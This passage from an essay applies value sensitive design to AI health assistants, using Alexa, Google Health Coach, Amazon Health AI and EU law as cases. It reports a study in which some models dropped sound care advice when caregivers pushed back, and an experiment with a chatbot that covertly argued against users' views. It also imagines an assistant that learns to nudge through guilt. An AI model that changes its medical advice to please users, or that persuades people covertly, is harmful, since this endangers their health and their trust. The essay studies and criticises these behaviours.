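| 7. Making sense | The assistant reports readings without calling them a failure, and keeps any explanation the person adds | Add "I had flu" to a week of high readings and check both the wording and the saved record |

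These requirements would rule out the prompt timed to low mood unless the person had agreed to it. They would also stop the assistant from using a firm refusal to decide when to try again. But an assistant with a hidden sponsor could still pass every check in the table.

The autonomy hierarchy does not cover the sponsor because Capasso and Umbrello attach transparent purposes to explicability and not to autonomy. But Floridi and colleagues write that transparency about a system's goal "follows directly from the principle of autonomy". A better autonomy hierarchy would therefore also include norm 4, with a requirement that the assistant disclose any payment before it makes a sponsored suggestion. A tester could check this by comparing the company's contracts with what the assistant says.

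### When the norms conflict

If the person asks why the assistant suggested a walk tonight, norm 4 calls for an explanation, perhaps that readings were high on three evenings and the step count was low. Norm 2 may call for withholding the step count, because someone who knows the rule can shake the phone until the prompts stop. Capasso and Umbrello acknowledge a "delicate tension" between the two norms. They also say that the seven norms have no order of priority, so the list doesn't determine which should take precedence.

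The conflict is milder than it looks, because norm 2 limits knowledge only "when appropriate". The original worry was that teachers might inflate grades to improve their own evaluations, and that police officers might behave well just long enough to lower their risk scores, which would harm other people. Someone who shakes a phone to escape a walking prompt mostly spoils their own record, so they should get the explanation. The case for withholding some details would be better if an insurer paid for steps. The decision depends on whom the gaming harms, a consideration that is not among the seven norms.

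Van de Poel describes four ways to deal with conflicting values, none of which Capasso and Umbrello use:

- put the values on a common scale and look for the best total;
- set a threshold for each value and accept a design that meets them all;
- specify one of the values differently;
- invent a design that avoids the conflict.

The third would work well here. Designers could protect the step count by checking the sensor data for implausible movement, without keeping the rule secret. This resolves the case, though deciding that the new safeguard is good enough still takes judgement.

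Using these norms as limits raises a deeper difficulty. Umbrello and van de Poel want them to help set conditions that every acceptable design must meet. Floridi and colleagues meant them more loosely. They expect designers to consider every factor, but allow them to leave one out for a clear and morally defensible reason. They also leave conflicts between factors to be resolved in context. A condition with such an open-ended exception gives users little protection, particularly if the company decides which reasons are defensible.

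### The missing ethical theory

Critics had already raised a more general version of this problem. Value sensitive design neither requires nor forbids commitment to a particular ethical theory. According to Umbrello and colleagues, Anders Albrechtslund and Noëmi Manders-Huits object that it therefore has no clear way to distinguish moral values from stakeholders' preferences. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren made a related criticism in 2018. Suppose most users said in interviews that they enjoyed hearing that they walked more than other people, whether or not it was true. The interviews would show what users prefer, but designers would need some other basis for forbidding the lie.

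Umbrello and van de Poel combine a fixed list of values with interviews. They argue that the list keeps designers from overlooking the usual ethical problems of AI, while interviews can reveal values that the list omits. The UN goals direct the project towards some social benefit, since a system could avoid harm without doing any good. They claim that this combination reduces the risk of ethical whitewashing, where a company uses a worthy goal to justify a product that violates basic principles. Under their scheme, a company could not excuse a breach of privacy by pointing to its contribution to public health.

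This is a good reply to companies that advertise goals and ignore limits. It answers the critics less well, because a list of agreed values doesn't explain why they matter or how much each should count. It also can't stop a company from attaching a respectable value to a requirement it wanted anyway. The fairness example shows how easily this can happen even without bad intent. It derives a prediction of user engagement from fairness, and the method includes no check that would mark this step as doubtful.

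*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) reports that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology, and recommends drawing on several rather than adopting one. Designers may not need to agree fully on theory. Van de Poel borrows Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same requirements for different reasons. For example, two people may both want an assistant to stop when told to, one because they value independence and the other because they hate being nagged.

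This seems the most promising defence of the method, but it depends on who takes part. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect those of marginalised ones. In the diabetes example, the company would probably choose the participants and write up the result, and the person who has to live with the prompts might never hear about it.

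## The Alexa case and what later evidence shows

Capasso and Umbrello applied value sensitive design to Alexa after Amazon had released the health functions, and they report no interviews, prototypes or tests. The case illustrates how a design team might organise its work, but it can't show that the method would have produced a better assistant.

The method has four stages: context, values, design requirements and prototyping. In the context stage, Capasso and Umbrello describe a company from outside healthcare that can now handle patients' data through a general-purpose device. They list needs it might serve, such as relieving pressure on Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and helping people take their medicines. But their account combines two separate ventures. In Britain, Alexa began to offer users general NHS health advice. In the United States, Amazon let health companies exchange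 patients' data through Alexa, and the personalised nudges were part of this venture.

The next two stages produce the values and the fairness hierarchy discussed above. The article then covers prototyping in a single paragraph. Capasso and Umbrello want designers to test mock-ups or small releases for ethical and social effects as well as technical faults. If they find a problem, they repeat the four stages. For Alexa, they suggest "pen testing" while deployment is limited, a term that normally means penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system. Such a test might reveal a way to steal someone's glucose readings, but not whether the person felt pestered. The health functions were also two and a half years old when the article appeared, so it was too late for a small first trial.

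### Who wrote the nudges

The American functions were "skills", which are roughly apps for Alexa. In its launch announcement, Amazon lists six, each from a different health organisation. "Health Nudges" appear only in the entry for Livongo, a company that coached people with chronic conditions. Livongo's members could ask Alexa for their last blood sugar reading and recent trends, and could receive nudges "personalized to them". Capasso and Umbrello mention that Amazon worked with six health companies, but they don't name Livongo, and they treat Amazon as the choice architect.

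In fact two companies shared that role. Livongo presumably decided what the nudges recommended, while Amazon controlled the device, the voice and the list of companies it invited to take part. This weakens one of the paper's inferences, because Amazon's handling of voice recordings is a reason to worry about Amazon but is little evidence of the goals behind Livongo's prompts. The division also makes accountability harder. A member who wanted to know why Alexa had suggested something would have needed an answer from Livongo, which they may not have associated with Alexa.

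The announcement also does not show that these were hypernudges, since personalisation alone is not enough. Amazon wrote in a later post, *How teams across Alexa are transforming healthcare in five important ways* (2022), that Livongo's skill reminded patients to check their glucose and gave them insights in real time. That could describe an adaptive system or a fairly simple one. Another skill in the original list, from the insurer Cigna, helped employees earn "personalized wellness incentives". If those rewards were large enough to matter, they were not nudges under Thaler and Sunstein's definition.

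Amazon published that post on 1 December 2022 and ended the programme days later. The HIPAA Journal's *Amazon Ends Support for Third Party HIPAA-Eligible Alexa Skills* (2022) explains that the programme had launched in April 2019 and let outside developers handle data covered by HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Amazon told these developers to withdraw their skills, and said it would remove any that remained on 9 December and delete the associated health data. It did not plan to notify users directly, but anyone who tried to open a removed skill would get a message that Alexa no longer supported it. Livongo's skill had apparently been removed already, since Becker's Hospital Review's *Amazon ends HIPAA compliance tool for Alexa* found only two of the original six still live on 6 December.

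Withdrawing a service is an example of the kind of power that concerns Capasso, though it is not manipulation, because people who relied on one of the remaining skills lost it through a decision they could neither foresee nor challenge. A design team could have met all seven norms within its own skill and still been unable to protect those users.

### What the Staffordshire patients reported

Capasso and Umbrello cite an early report on the Staffordshire pilot, which describes 50 patients who received an Alexa device with a screen. The team had so far surveyed 30 of them by phone, and nearly all reported more independence.

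A fuller evaluation, evidently of the same pilot, followed in the month the article appeared. In *Digital personal assistants are smart ways for assistive technology*, Balasubramanian, Beaney and Chambers (2021) collected the views of 44 patients and seven informal carers through a survey and two focus groups. Participants were aged 50 to 90 and had conditions including diabetes, dementia and depression. They had used the device for at least two months, and 40 of the 44 patients used it daily. Many valued reminders about medicines and appointments. Some people with diabetes believed they controlled their blood sugar better, and a few said their levels had fallen.

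These reports are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of an effect. The team recruited people it could easily reach, had no comparison group and relied on participants' own accounts. In its interview guide, the team also invited favourable answers by asking what was good about Alexa "as an aid to improve your health & wellbeing", though it asked what could be better too.

The independence was mostly practical. People remembered to lock the door, take food out of the oven and turn up for appointments. That is valuable and may leave someone freer to live as they choose, but it differs from the right to make meaningful decisions about treatment. The two can even diverge, as greater independence from daily visits came with closer observation. One patient's reminders also went to her mother's phone, and another's husband used the device to know where she was, which she said she didn't mind.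 The pilot used Alexa's ordinary features and did not test personalised health nudges like Livongo's, so it supports a claim about reminders better than one about nudging.

### Why monitoring has to continue

A trial before release would still not be enough for a system that keeps learning. In the original version of the four stages, Umbrello and van de Poel extend prototyping over a system's whole life, because learning can "disembody" the values that designers built in. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out returns for extra checks. To avoid bias, the designers remove ethnicity from the data, and then postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still come to act as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can see by inspecting the network.

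The same could happen to the evening prompt. Suppose the designers forbid reproachful wording, and the assistant passes every test at launch. Over the next few months, it learns that this person walks more often when the prompt mentions their late father, who also had diabetes. That prompt contains no reproachful wording, but it works through guilt. The designers could discover this only by examining the prompts the assistant produced after launch.

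Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend a series of gradually larger trials, like those for new drugs, followed by monitoring and redesign. They also suggest training a system to meet the value itself, so the tax network would be trained to make unbiased selections as well as detect fraud. Capasso and Umbrello keep the repeated cycle but tie testing to a period of limited deployment. Umbrello and van de Poel's version is better for an assistant that adapts to each user.

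Even a model that learns nothing after release can pass a short test and fail in longer use. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 450 cases about the care of children, older adults and animals. Another model played the caregiver and asked follow-up questions, in conversations of up to five turns. All but one of the models gave appropriate first answers in at least 88 percent of cases. But even when the caregiver expressed no preference, some models had switched to inappropriate advice by the fifth turn in many of the cases they first got right. Depending on the model, the advice stayed appropriate in 59.2 to 96.1 percent of those cases.

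When the caregiver asked for a clinically worse option, the rate of switching rose by a further 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points. An AI judge scored the answers, and two medical trainees reviewed a sample of 60 conversations. The simulated caregivers may have been more persistent than real ones, but the result is still a warning about norm 3. An assistant should let people ignore or change its suggestions without changing its account of what is medically sound just because they pushed.

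### Do nudges work, and does hiding them help?

Capasso and Umbrello wrote in 2021 that little research had examined whether digital nudges improve healthcare, citing a 2018 overview of health apps. The walking trial by Aguilera and colleagues has since given some support to adaptive nudging, but extra steps don't establish that participants' diabetes improved or that they felt free to ignore the texts. To test the paper's concerns, a trial would need to record refusals, complaints and whether participants understood why they had received a message.

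A large experiment outside health has now tested the fear of hidden influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

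This is good evidence against the idea that an AI system can easily change people's minds without their noticing, but it applies only partly to health. The chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, while a health assistant can raise the subject of walking every evening. The chatbot also argued against what people already believed, whereas most people with diabetes already think exercise is good for them and need only encouragement. Even a small average effect could matter if a company produced it in millions of homes. The objection to deceiving people also doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

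The open conversation may be the more useful result for designers, because it suggests that a company can influence people effectively without hiding that it is doing so. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the researchers assigned people to a persuasive conversation that real users could refuse. But an assistant that openly makes the case for a walk, to someone who has agreed to listen, deserves at least as much attention from designers as one that works in the background.

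### The assistants of 2026

Large technology companies now offer health assistants far more capable than the Alexa skills of 2019. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Microsoft introduced Copilot Health in March. Apple is at an earlier stage. In November, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app* that Apple and the clinical AI company OpenEvidence would study what makes people trust health AI and how good its answers are. Apple could use the findings to develop products.

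Amazon now offers its own health assistant, Health AI, which began in the app of One Medical, a healthcare company that Amazon bought in 2023. In March 2026 Amazon extended it to its main website and app, where, according to Health Tech World's *Amazon launches Health AI agent* (2026), people can use it without a Prime subscription or One Medical membership. As Amazon describes it, Health AI mainly responds to requests. It explains test results, answers questions about symptoms, helps people choose between a virtual visit, an appointment and urgent care, and renews prescriptions, which they can fill at Amazon Pharmacy.

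This arrangement fits Capasso and Umbrello's worry much better than the Livongo skill did. The company that helps a person decide whether to see a clinician also sells the visit, for $29 after any introductory offer, and can sell the medicine. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can’t* (2026) presents the combination as an advantage because a Prime member who asks about a symptom can get a clinician's response and a prescription delivered to their door. The arrangement is convenient and doesn't prove that the advice favours Amazon, but it does give Amazon a financial interest in the advice.

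Amazon monitors the system in use. Chain Store Age's *Amazon expands agentic AI health assistant access, gives Prime perks* describes "auditor" agents that review conversations in real time and "sentinel" agents that watch the whole system, with a route to human clinicians. This resembles the lifelong monitoring that Umbrello and van de Poel want. Whether it protects autonomy depends on what the auditors check for, because a conversation with no medical errors can still steer someone towards the company's own clinic.

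The closest match to the assistant in the diabetes example is Google Health Coach, which contacts users unprompted. Google (2026) announced on 7 May that it was becoming available globally, and promises "timely insights and nudges" that help users reach their goals. Google's public descriptions allow a partial check of the coach against the seven norms.

The Coach does best on norm 3, which concerns interventions. New users can describe their goals, routine, equipment and injuries in an introductory conversation, and they can change their goals at any time by telling the Coach. This partly answers the objection that designers choose the goal for the user. But changing a goal is different from refusing a prompt, so a tester would still want to say "stop suggesting walks" and see what happens over the following month.

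Google also released the product in steps, as norm 1 requires. It began with a preview for eligible Android users in the United States who paid for Fitbit Premium, and asked them for feedback. Google warned in *Fitbit's personal health coach in public preview is here* that there would be "some gaps" at first. That is candid, but norm 1 also calls for testable requirements, and a general promise of improvement can't be tested. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* similarly describes an iterative process that draws on feedback from users and scientists.

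The Coach does less well on norm 5, which covers privacy and consent. According to Google's *Personal health coach built with Gemini*, a help page from the preview period, the Coach drew on data from Fitbit devices, the user's profile and other companies' apps. It automatically saved what people told it as "Coach Notes" and used them to tailor later guidance. A person who mentioned a bereavement to explain a week without exercise might not expect that remark to influence the Coach's prompts months later. Asking before saving sensitive notes would fit the norm better.

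Google advertises that the Coach does "the heavy lifting" and cuts through the noise. Many users will want that, but under norm 7, designers should leave people able to make their own sense of their lives, and what a system filters out as noise may matter to the person. Google includes the Coach in a paid plan that starts at $9.99, which supports Capasso and Umbrello's concern that such assistants will mainly help those who can afford them.

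### Where European law draws the line

The same help page states that the Coach is not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition. Such statements matter legally in the European Union, where software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) examines how design choices affect the legal status of a chatbot for stroke survivors. Researchers in human-computer interaction made the first assessments, which four legal scholars reviewed over three rounds.

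They found that unprompted advice does not by itself make a chatbot a medical device, and that what triggers the advice matters more. A daily tip that every user receives, such as a general reminder to keep active, is unlikely to make the chatbot a medical device. Advice based on a person's known condition, or on a prediction of their health needs, probably will, so the evening prompt about rising glucose would probably qualify the assistant as one. A device in class IIa or above, which covers most software that informs treatment decisions, also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so its maker must manage risks, provide human oversight and submit to outside review.

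The AI Act treats manipulation separately. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, it bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or deception, or that exploit vulnerabilities, in a way that materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. They set out six principles to help designers comply with the ban. The examples below apply them to the person with diabetes.

| Principle | Acceptable nudge | Manipulation |
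|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Offers a walk now, later or not at all | Warns that treatment will fail without a walk tonight |
| Transparency | Mentions the two-week trend behind the suggestion | Gives an instruction and no reason |
| Truthfulness | Reports the person's own step count | Invents a group of patients who walk more |
| Proportionality | Explains that walking can help to lower glucose | Promises that walking will prevent complications |
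| Care with vulnerabilities | Suggests a shorter walk to someone who is tired | Uses guilt about the family |
| Alignment with the user's goals | Refers to a goal the person set | Imposes a target they never chose |

Marsfeldt and colleagues say manipulations of this kind lead to exclusion under the AI Act. That seems too strong, given their own summary of the ban. An invented comparison group, like the one in the study by Yom-Tov and colleagues, is deceptive. But a lie that gets someone to take a safe walk is unlikely to cause significant harm, so it might break the principle of truthfulness without falling under the ban. The same goes for a prompt timed to low mood, unless it worsens the person's condition or pushes them into something riskier than a walk.

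Other laws fill part of the gap. Marsfeldt and colleagues note that EU consumer law bans hidden or misleading commercial influence, which would prohibit the pharmacy chain's secret sponsorship even if the walk did the person good. Separate rules restrict the promotion of prescription drugs to the public. The benevolent assistant that offers no settings and no way to complain would not fall under the ban on manipulation, since it deceives nobody and exploits no weakness. If it counted as a class IIa device, an outside body would at least have to review it, but the person with diabetes would still have no way to challenge tonight's prompt.
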